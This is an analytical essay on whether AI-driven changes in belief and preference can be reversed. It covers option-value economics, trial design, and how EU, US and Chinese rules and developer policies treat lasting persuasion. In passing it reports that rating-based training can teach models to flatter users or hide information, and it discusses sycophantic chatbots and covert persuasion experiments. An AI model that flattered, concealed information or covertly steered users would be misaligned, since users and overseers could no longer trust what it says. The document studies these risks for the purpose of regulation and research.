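A change in someone's beliefs or preferences can be acceptable even if it can't be undone. A woman who learns that her closest friend informed on her to the secret police can't unlearn it, and she may be grateful to know. Parents can't go back to being people who never had their child, and most wouldn't want to. Learning to read is also nearly impossible to undo. If acceptable changes had to be reversible, we would have to fault whoever brought about any of these.

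Reversing a change in belief is not enough to make the change acceptable. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that his wife is having an affair, and the company corrects the mistake the next morning. He believes the correction completely, so the reversal ratio is 1, but he still had a terrible night and someone owes him an apology for it. If the company had planned the lie to keep him talking, it would have wronged him even if he had slept soundly. Similarly, the quick rebuttals in the conspiracy experiments made the deception easier to justify, but it still needed justification.

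I think reversibility matters mainly as evidence of whether someone can still examine a change and act on what they find. It is imperfect evidence, as the example of the fox shows. A parent can't reverse parenthood but can still admit to regrets, listen to criticism and advise a friend against having children. A cult member may be free to leave at any time, but that is little evidence that she can examine her beliefs if she has learned to treat every doubt as a betrayal.

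Researchers could measure that ability. They could tell some users of a companion app a fact that bears on their attachment, such as that the company had tuned the companion's warmth to increase use, and tell others something irrelevant, such as that the company had redesigned its logo. Users might reasonably keep the companion after learning the first fact. But if no relevant fact changed anyone's attachment, or if the news about the logo changed it just as much, their endorsement of it would count for very little.

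Being able to undo a change is useful even when nobody can yet tell whether the change is good or bad, because people then have time to find out.

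## How irreversibility bears on limits for persuasive AI

Economists can put a value on that time. They use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until people know more, and they first worked it out for forests. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can be a reason to restrict it. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, recounts their example of a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could preserve for recreation or open to logging. If they preserve it this year, they can still allow logging next year, but they can't preserve a virgin forest that has already been logged.

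Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road through the public forests around Paris. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain benefit with its average choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk. *Metis AI* (2026) argues that most AI systems have the same flaw, because their designers treat a commitment that unfolds over time as a one-off calculation.

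### A two-period example

Suppose a company could add a feature to its chatbot that makes users more trusting of strangers. There is a 0.6 probability that the added trust is good for users, in which case it is worth +10 in each of two periods. Otherwise, it is worth −10 in each period. Other researchers are studying the question, so everyone will learn the answer at the end of the first period even if the company waits to add the feature.

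If the company can freely undo the influence, it will do so after the first period if the news is bad:

$$\text{act now} = \underbrace{0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10}_{\text{period 1: } 2} + \underbrace{0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0}_{\text{period 2: } 6} = 8.$$

If it waits, it gains nothing in the first period and adds the feature in the second only if the news is good:

$$\text{wait} = 0 + 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6.$$

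So it should act. If nobody can undo the influence, however, a bad one continues through the second period:

$$\text{act now} = (0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10) + (0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10) = 2 + 2 = 4.$$

Waiting is still worth 6, so now the company should wait.

This conclusion holds only if the company learns something while it waits. If it learns nothing, it faces the same odds in the second period, and acting then is worth 2, compared with 4 for acting at once. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a guide to cost-benefit analysis, also concludes that delay has no benefit if nobody can resolve the ignorance. "We should wait until we know more" is therefore a poor argument for a limit on AI unless someone is finding out more.

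Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines option value as the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting. Here that is $6 - 2 = 4$. Option value can't be negative, because someone who learns the truth can ignore it.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that an irreversible action can still be the right one. If the probability of a good influence is $p$, acting irreversibly is worth $2(20p - 10)$ and waiting is worth $10p$, so acting is better when $p$ is above two-thirds. The threshold for a reversible influence is one half.

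Most real influence lies between freely reversible and permanent. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, describes reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how far an effect would fade by itself and how far people could reverse it if they tried. Let $r$ be the share of a bad influence that remains in the second period. Acting now is worth $8 - 4r$, which beats waiting only if $r$ is below one half. A correction with a reversal ratio of 0.43, like the short debunking of the article on trickle-down economics, would leave $r$ at 0.57, which is too high to justify acting first and correcting later with these invented stakes.

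### Learning from a small trial

In the example, the truth becomes known whatever the company does. This is often unrealistic for AI, because nobody can learn how a year with a new companion app affects people until some have spent a year with it. Fisher and Hanemann describe a similar case in oil exploration, where a company has to drill some wells to find out whether there is oil. When acting is the only way to get information, the case for some action becomes stronger, and the best amount depends on how much action it takes to learn something useful. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the usual case for waiting can even disappear, and illustrates this with genetically modified organisms.

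A small trial may capture most of the value of waiting. Suppose the influence is irreversible, and the company gives the feature to 5% of users in the first period. If the trial reveals the truth, the average value per user is

$$0.05 \times 4 + 0.95 \times 6 = 5.9.$$

This is nearly as good as waiting for free information, and much better than releasing the feature to everyone (4) or waiting without learning anything (2). But the people in the trial bear the risk for everyone else, so they should know about it and agree to it.

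Simulated people can't yet replace human participants. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) tested how well AI models could reproduce 15 social science experiments. General-purpose models exaggerated the effects of the treatments and often produced effects where the human studies had found none. They correctly showed no effect in only 2 to 5 comparisons, while a model trained on human experiments did so in 14. Such a model might help researchers choose what to test, but they would still have to run the tests on people.

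It is also unclear what would count as learning the truth about a changed preference. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that the outcomes of transformative choices are not simply unknown facts awaiting better prediction. Suppose that a prospective user goes ahead only if a friend endorses the change. With the endorsement rates from the vampire example (95% for a good change, 90% for a bad one), waiting is worth

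$$0.6 \times 0.95 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 0.90 \times 10 = 2.1,$$

hardly more than the 2 from learning nothing. A large trial could do better if researchers knew how often people endorse good and bad changes, but nobody does. They would need other evidence, such as whether users still see their friends, and whether the change is one they said in advance they would accept.

### When one model advises everyone

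Suppose a million people each ask a different adviser the same question, and each adviser has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. About 100,000 people get the wrong answer, and the other 900,000 can point out the error. If they all ask the same model instead, there is a 90% chance that nobody gets the wrong answer and a 10% chance that everybody does. The average number of people misled is the same, but if the model is wrong, none of them has the right answer to correct the others.

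Using several models may not solve the problem, because they can make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection between them, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

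The evidence is weaker for open-ended answers, which are more like persuasion. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a claim that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. It found that between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers expressing different ideas still passed the original test for similarity, because answers to the same question resemble each other anyway. Prompting the models differently also produced more varied answers. The paper doesn't settle whether the models converge.

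A fault that affects all of a chatbot's users also needn't push them towards the same belief. A chatbot that agrees too readily will encourage left-wing users to move left and right-wing users to move right, so a survey of their average opinion would find no change.

Wide use of AI also leaves fewer unaffected people for a control group, which is already a problem in language research. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found that some of the words AI models overuse have become more common in unscripted spoken English. AI influence is a plausible but unproven explanation, and the researchers had to work hard to ensure their data were valid. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that people absorb the models' most common patterns into how they write and think. If so, even people who never use a chatbot may be influenced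 by it through their colleagues.

Releasing a persuasive system to everyone at once leaves no unexposed group for comparison, which destroys some of the information that would show whether the release was a mistake. Releasing it region by region would preserve a comparison for a while, though people could still spread its influence by talking to people in other regions. If everyone uses the same model, the developer can fix a problem for all users at once, which nobody can do with a rumour that spreads from person to person. But fixing the model doesn't correct the beliefs of people who have already stopped using it.

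### Objections to precaution

**Failing to persuade can also cause irreversible harm.** A parent who is unsure about the measles vaccine might ask a chatbot for advice. If the chatbot stays neutral to avoid influencing her and her child catches measles, the harm may be permanent. Sunstein makes the same point about the environment, where cutting fossil fuel use can increase reliance on nuclear power, which carries its own irreversible risks. In the two-period example, even an irreversible influence is worth starting now if waiting causes a lasting loss of more than 2.

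This is a good reason not to ban AI persuasion altogether. It is a much weaker objection to a ban on false claims, because the case for the measles vaccine can be made without them. In the conspiracy experiments, telling the model to be accurate did little to weaken its arguments against false theories. The evidence for the vaccine also puts the probability that persuasion is good well above two-thirds.

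**A limit on AI persuasion can preserve beliefs that earlier influences produced.** People have already absorbed advertising, propaganda and years of algorithmic feeds, so protecting their present views may protect the results of worse persuasion. In one example, a system preserves Bob's conspiracy beliefs because he held them at the start. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* adds that asking him again later might not help, since by then he may repeat what the system has reinforced. Kanwal and Tran accept that measuring change against what would happen without intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

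The objection applies to limits on how far someone's views may move, but not to most limits on method. A chatbot that is forbidden to lie can still argue someone out of a prejudice. Kanwal and Tran also suggest choosing a comparison that suits the setting, so developers might compare an AI tutor with a human tutor instead of with no tutor. But that choice involves a judgement about which changes are desirable.

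**Limits on honest argument are paternalistic.** We don't limit how many persuasive books adults can read, and an adult who wants to hear the best case for veganism from an AI every day for a month should presumably be free to. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should give more weight to users' long-term well-being, but admit that this raises questions of paternalism, partly because cultures have different standards of well-being.

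A rule can restrict the company without restricting the user. For example, if a rule bars a company from rewarding its model for making people want more of its product, users can still ask for any argument they like. A compulsory cap on conversations does restrict willing adults, so the objection to restricting them mostly succeeds in that case. Letting people set their own caps would avoid that objection.

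**The effects in daily use may be too small to matter.** Eight weeks of hidden arguments for or against a basic income would have shifted only about 1 vote in 100. An irreversible change also has to be harmful and fairly large before it justifies special precautions. Sunstein's example is losing a wisdom tooth, which is permanent but doesn't justify them. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value, the benefit of keeping choices open, mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right.

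The two-period example partly supports this objection. If the stakes were 0.1 per person instead of 10, waiting would be better than acting by only 0.02 per person, so a limit that burdened each user by more than that would do more harm than good. But across 100 million users, the benefit adds up to 2 million, which could easily justify a one-time burden on the developer. Small effects are therefore an argument against limits that inconvenience every user, but not against a single trial or a change in training. We also can't infer much from the average effect about the few people who develop delusions, or about much heavier use than the stealth experiment tested.

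### Assessing particular limits

Some laws and company policies already contain versions of the limits below. The table shows which of the four reversibility tests each limit mainly serves.

| Limit | Test | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate claims only | Correction | Leaves fewer false beliefs to correct |
| Disclosure | Unaided revision | Gives people a reason to re-examine a view |
| Records of conversations | Correction | Lets a later rebuttal answer the actual claims |
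| Caps on repeated exposure | Withdrawal | Stops use before a habit or attachment outlasts it |
| No training reward for changing what users want | Fading | Removes an incentive to keep renewing a change |
| Trials with a withdrawal group | Fading and withdrawal | Shows what remains before everyone is exposed |
| Stricter rules for children | Unaided revision | Protects people who are still learning to judge |

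Requiring **accurate claims** is the limit with the best direct evidence. The accuracy instruction more than halved the model's persuasiveness when it argued for conspiracy theories, although true statements can still mislead. Kanwal and Tran propose a broader rule, that a system should not increase the expected error in factual beliefs that shape someone's preferences. This would cover a misleading selection of true facts, but the developer would need to know what the person believes and what is true. Either rule requires someone to decide which claims are accurate, and a cautious developer might make its model refuse to discuss anything controversial. Neither rule would stop a propagandist who runs a model privately.

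**Disclosure** takes little effort, but general warnings have mostly failed to reduce AI influence. The warning about political bias worked, but it also made people resist accurate information. Disclosure to an independent auditor could achieve more than a label on the screen. An auditor with access to the hidden instructions in the stealth experiment could have found the attempt at persuasion in a few minutes, while a user would have had to infer it from scattered remarks.

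The conspiracy experiments indirectly support keeping records, because the successful rebuttals drew on a full transcript of the first conversation. Without a transcript, a company that discovers a fault can tell users only that something they heard earlier may have been wrong. Keeping records costs the company a modest amount now, and it needs to use them only if it later finds a problem.

The main drawback of keeping records of conversations is the risk to privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, politics and marriages, and nobody can undo a leak. A company could also use the records to become more persuasive. Storing them on the user's device would reduce both risks, and the company could send the device a list of false claims to check them against. Nobody has tested whether a correction still works months after the conversation. Since fact-checks can lose most of their effect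 within two weeks, users would probably also need reminders.

**Caps on exposure** could limit either the influence itself or the time people spend with a system. Kanwal and Tran take the first approach. Let $\Delta_t$ be the gap at time $t$ between users' average preferences with the system and what they would be under a baseline, such as not having it. Their rule requires

$$\Delta_t \le \delta \ \text{ at every time } t, \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t \le B,$$

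where $\delta$ and $B$ are limits that someone has to choose. Kanwal and Tran describe the limit $\delta$ as controlling the speed of change, but as written it controls the distance from the baseline. That is actually more useful against slow drift. Finley, whose interest in jazz rose by 4 points a week, would exceed a limit of 5 in the second week.

Lasting influence uses up more of the budget $B$ than brief influence. An 8-point change that halves every week uses up about 16 points ($8 + 4 + 2 + \dots$), while one that stays at 8 points for a year uses up 416. This is close to what a concern with reversibility requires. But the formula averages over possible outcomes, so opposite changes can cancel out, and measuring the system's influence requires a comparison group of people who don't have it.

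Time limits are simpler but might not prevent these changes. The participants who came to want an AI companion had talked to the warm chatbot for only five to ten minutes each weekday, so a cap of an hour a day would not have affected them. Compulsory caps could also cut off a lonely person on a bad night. There is better evidence for voluntary limits, which reduced use in the phone experiment and which people wanted to keep.

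**Removing training rewards for changing what users want** addresses the cause more directly. But the evidence for it comes from proofs and simulations, and no experiment with real users seems to have shown that it reduces lasting influence. These rewards can also be indirect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* points out that training on people's ratings can teach a model to win approval by flattery or by hiding information.

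Denton and colleagues warn that rewarding longer-term measures may not help either. Some recommender systems moved from counting clicks to counting how long users stay with the platform, which can worsen addiction. They want developers to train for long-term well-being, but a system that plans further ahead has more opportunity to gain by changing its users. It may be safer to keep long-term measures out of the training reward and use them only to decide whether to release the finished system. The limit would also need an exception for changes that people ask for, because tutors and therapy chatbots exist to change their users.

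**Trials with a withdrawal group** would provide the evidence that the other limits lack. A company could randomly assign volunteers to use a new system for three months, use it for six months, or go without it, and survey everyone for a year. Comparing the three-month group with the group that never used the system would show which changes remain after people stop using it.

A large company could run a trial of the required size. Judging from the original confidence interval, a trial like the one on AI companions would need about 3,500 people at the follow-up to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect if half of the original 5.8 points remained after withdrawal. If 69% returned, the trial would have to start with about 5,000.

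Denton and colleagues note that long studies are difficult to scale and that their results are hard to trace to a particular model behaviour. Random assignment makes tracing easier if the researchers vary one behaviour at a time. The delay is a bigger problem, because users would have to wait for any benefits and the developer might replace the model before the trial ended. Testing features that carry over from one model to the next, such as warmth or long-term memory, would keep the results useful for longer.

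**Stricter rules for children** have less evidence behind them than their popularity suggests, because nearly all the AI trials described so far recruited adults. There are still good reasons for caution. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and peer influence. Denton and colleagues cite a study of American and Hong Kong adolescents that linked confiding only in chatbots to a weaker sense of meaning, although unhappy teenagers may also be more likely to confide in chatbots. Children also have no settled adult preferences to return to, and a lasting change could affect many more years of their lives.

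Strict age checks would require adults to prove their age too, and a ban could cut off a child who can't safely talk to a parent. A narrower rule would limit how warmly chatbots behave towards children but still let chatbots help with homework. The extra warmth brought adults no detectable benefit in the four-week trial, so children might lose little if chatbots were less warm.

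## What laws and developers' policies say about lasting influence

Few laws or company policies distinguish lasting influence from temporary influence. The European Union's guidance on manipulative AI does, as does one of OpenAI's criteria for deciding which dangers to track. Rules on companion chatbots mostly require reminders or ban particular features, regardless of how users are affected afterwards.

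### The EU ban on manipulation

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, restricts AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques (the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*). It bans such a system only if the system distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

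The AI Act's ban doesn't mention how long an effect lasts, and the Act doesn't define "significant" harm. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list several considerations for judging whether harm is significant, including its severity, its scale, the vulnerability of the people affected, and its "duration and reversibility". Long-lasting or irreversible harm typically counts as significant, while short-term and reversible effects might count as less significant, "unless they occur frequently".

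That exception matters for a chatbot people use every day because, on this reading, it counts against a system that keeps renewing an effect that would otherwise fade.

However, under the guidelines, the ban depends on whether the harm lasts, not on whether the change of mind does. The ban does not cover a false belief that someone holds for ten years without acting on it, but it could cover one that a company corrects the next morning if the person emptied a savings account overnight. The European Commission includes forming opinions and beliefs in its account of distorted decisions, but the main harms it lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic.

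A wish for an AI companion is hard to place on that list. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make users emotionally dependent, which encourages addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicidal behaviour. It is less clear whether a regulator would treat lasting dependence as significant harm if it did not lead to a severe harm like this.

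The ban is suited to addressing slow influence in some ways. It applies even if nobody intended the manipulation, and regulators can act before harm occurs. The Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up over time without being obvious at first. Regulators would normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but they can consider particular individuals when the manipulation is personalised. However, they would still need scientific grounds for expecting the harm, and there is little long-term evidence.

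The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the ban's wording. It added bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026.

The guidelines aren't binding. In *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A court could therefore disagree that irreversible harm is typically significant.

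The guidelines also allow research that could provide better evidence, giving studies of how people respond to deceptive AI as an example of what the Act permits. A study that persuades volunteers and then tries to correct them should therefore be legal if it also follows ethical standards and other EU laws. Real-world tests don't automatically get the same exemption, so an experiment like the eight-week stealth study might need more legal care.

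### When the law counts an outcome as reversible

Article 7 of the Act addresses reversibility more directly. It lets the Commission add new uses to a list of high-risk AI systems, whose developers have extra duties. A new use must belong to an area already on the list, such as education or employment, and must threaten health, safety or fundamental rights at least as seriously as the uses already listed. One criterion for judging the threat is how far the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical solutions available.

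Under the same clause, outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights don't count as easily reversible. Read literally, this makes the criterion nearly redundant, because the Commission can add a use only if the use threatens one of those three things. If an AI wrongly refused a child a school place and an official restored it the next day, the refusal would be classed as not easily reversible, as would a delusion that lasted for months, provided the refusal affected the child's rights and the delusion affected someone's health.

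Such a rule is reasonable because a company could otherwise argue that it can patch any harm later. But under this rule, the Act's plainest reference to reversibility doesn't require anyone to find out how reversible an outcome is. The criterion also seems designed for decisions, which an official can change, rather than for what people believe or want.

Article 7 lets the Commission add new uses only within the existing areas, so the Commission couldn't use it to add companion chatbots as a whole. The article doesn't apply until 2 December 2027, because the 2026 amendments delayed the rules on high-risk systems.

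The EU's clearest definition of a lasting harm is in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI models can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter describes a risk as difficult or impossible to reverse if it creates permanent changes or "persistent changes that require extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate". This is one of six features that help developers identify systemic risks, which could affect the EU on a large scale.

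Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They don't have to show first that the manipulation is irreversible. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

Whether a change meets the definition of a lasting harm depends on how many people the AI has influenced, because a change that is easy to reverse in one person can be hard to reverse across a population. The rebuttals in the conspiracy experiments took one further conversation per person, which is not an extraordinary effort. Having that conversation with ten million people, many of whom had stopped using the chatbot, might well require extraordinary effort.

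The Code has two gaps on lasting influence. It defines "post-market monitoring" as ending when the developer retires the model, which is when a withdrawal test could begin. A developer could retire a popular companion model, stop monitoring it and never learn whether users' attachment to it faded. The Code also calls for tests that predict how a model will behave outside the test, but for manipulation, predicting how people will behave, including after they stop using the model, is at least as important.

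### Rules for companion chatbots

New York's first law on AI companions took effect in late 2025. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires operators to tell every user that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, state legislator Alex Bores said that the reminder interrupts the process of "developing feelings and emotional attachment".

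This claim can be tested, but the trial by Kirk and colleagues gives little reason for optimism. The participants knew they were talking to an AI, and their chats were far too short to trigger a three-hour reminder.

California's first companion chatbot law, which followed in January 2026, has stricter rules for children than for adults. If operators know a user is a minor, the California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires them to tell the user that they are talking to an AI and to remind them at least every three hours to take a break. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, operators must notify other users only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human.

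The law firm ZwillGen points out that the California law requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* adds that operators must report each year how many users they referred to crisis services. That figure reflects how often a chatbot detected a problem, but not whether anyone recovered.

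According to a summary by the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have restricted giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals and encouraging them to use the chatbot more. The enacted law dropped these restrictions. The restriction on unpredictable rewards was probably the part of the bill most relevant to whether a habit could be undone. Psychologists have long known that animals and people tend to persist longer without a reward if earlier rewards came unpredictably.

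In September 2026, California went further by passing laws that will require chatbot developers to publish annual assessments of the risks to children and submit to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the new laws also limit chatbot sessions. The annual assessment would be a good place to report on children who had stopped using a chatbot, though a company might prefer to check only for harmful content.

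New York followed in October 2026 with a law that bans a dozen kinds of "unsafe" features for users under 18, starting on 1 January 2027. They include building emotional dependency, pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) explains that the ban also protects users whose age the company hasn't checked. The law covers most chatbots that can talk about anything, not only those that companies market as companions. The state can seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

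The New York law doesn't require the state to prove that a child's dependence lasts. This makes the law easier to enforce, and it is sensible when nobody has good evidence on how long children's dependence lasts. But someone still has to decide when a friendly chatbot is building dependence, and that may be hard to tell from the conversations, since the warmest chatbot doesn't necessarily create the most attachment.

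The penalties could affect whether a change can be undone. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that they could include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data. A shutdown would suddenly remove a companion that some children were attached to. If the data included their conversations, destroying it would protect their privacy but also remove the record needed to correct specific changes. A court could make the loss less sudden by ordering a gradual closure, and could require a follow-up survey to learn about the effects.

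Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 dealt more with how people stop using AI. They would have required providers of human-like AI services to assess how dependent users were, intervene when users showed signs of addiction, remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. Children would have needed a guardian's consent to use an AI for emotional companionship. Providers would also have had to give notice before removing a feature, which would at least have given GPT-4o's most attached users time to prepare.

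### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution, which the company published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, says Claude should change minds through legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. One warning sign is that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or that the person would be upset to find out. This resembles the philosophical test of whether a person would keep a preference after learning where it came from.

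Under the constitution, Claude should also encourage independent thinking rather than reliance on itself. Some reliance is fine if the person would endorse it on reflection, such as when someone asks for code they don't want to learn to write. Claude should consider reversibility when it weighs harms in general, but the constitution's criteria for manipulation are the method of influence and the person's likely endorsement, not how long the effect lasts. As the vampire example showed, endorsement is weak evidence if the influence itself produced it.

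OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Faithfulness has the same weakness as endorsement, because if months of conversation have changed what someone wants, a model that is faithful to the new intent may be serving a preference it helped create. OpenAI had addressed attachment more directly in an update a year earlier, which instructed models to support users' relationships with other people and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

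### Which company frameworks cover persuasion

Developers also publish frameworks for deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release without more safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally tracked persuasion alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would instead handle it through the Model Spec, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

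Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the harm is "instantaneous or irremediable". Few company rules give reversibility so much weight. A gradual change in people's beliefs could meet this criterion only if nobody could feasibly remedy it. That is hard to establish without testing whether people recover, and a company that doesn't track persuasion has less reason to run such tests. The criterion could therefore exclude slow influence simply because nobody has studied it for long enough.

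Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, over the course of their interactions with the model, causing severe harm on a large scale. "Substantially" refers to the size of a change, not its duration, so a large shift just before an election could still meet the threshold even if it vanished in a week. This is reasonable, since the election result would remain.

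### What developers test before release

Developers' published persuasion tests mostly measure immediate effects. Before OpenAI dropped its persuasion category, it had models write replies to posts on the forum r/ChangeMyView and asked people to compare how persuasive the model and human replies were. In another test, one model tried to talk a second model into donating money. Neither test could show whether a person's change of mind would last. The follow-ups at one month and ten months and the experiments with corrections were part of research studies, and none was a condition for releasing a model.

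Several rules therefore depend on facts that no standard test before release seems to measure. The table suggests how researchers could measure them.

| Text | What someone needs to know | A test that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on manipulation | Whether psychological harm is long-lasting or irreversible | Survey former users for months after they stop, alongside a control group |
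| EU Code of Practice | Whether undoing a change takes extraordinary effort | Offer a correction to a random half of former users, and record its cost, reach and effect |
| New York's 2026 law | Whether a feature builds emotional dependency in children | Compare how adults react to losing versions with and without the feature, then study children already using similar products |
| China's 2025 draft | How dependent each user is | Check the provider's estimates against what happens when users try to stop |
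| Anthropic's constitution | Whether people would endorse their reliance on reflection | Ask them before they start, during use and several weeks after stopping |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Whether beliefs change substantially over many interactions | Randomly assign weeks of conversations, then measure beliefs after a break |

Most of these tests take months, which is awkward for companies that release several models a year. Measuring recovery after a correction would be much quicker. A developer that already pays people to talk with a persuasive model could give a random half of them a rebuttal after the conversation, then survey everyone again two weeks later. The other half could receive the rebuttal after that survey, provided the model had used only accurate arguments.
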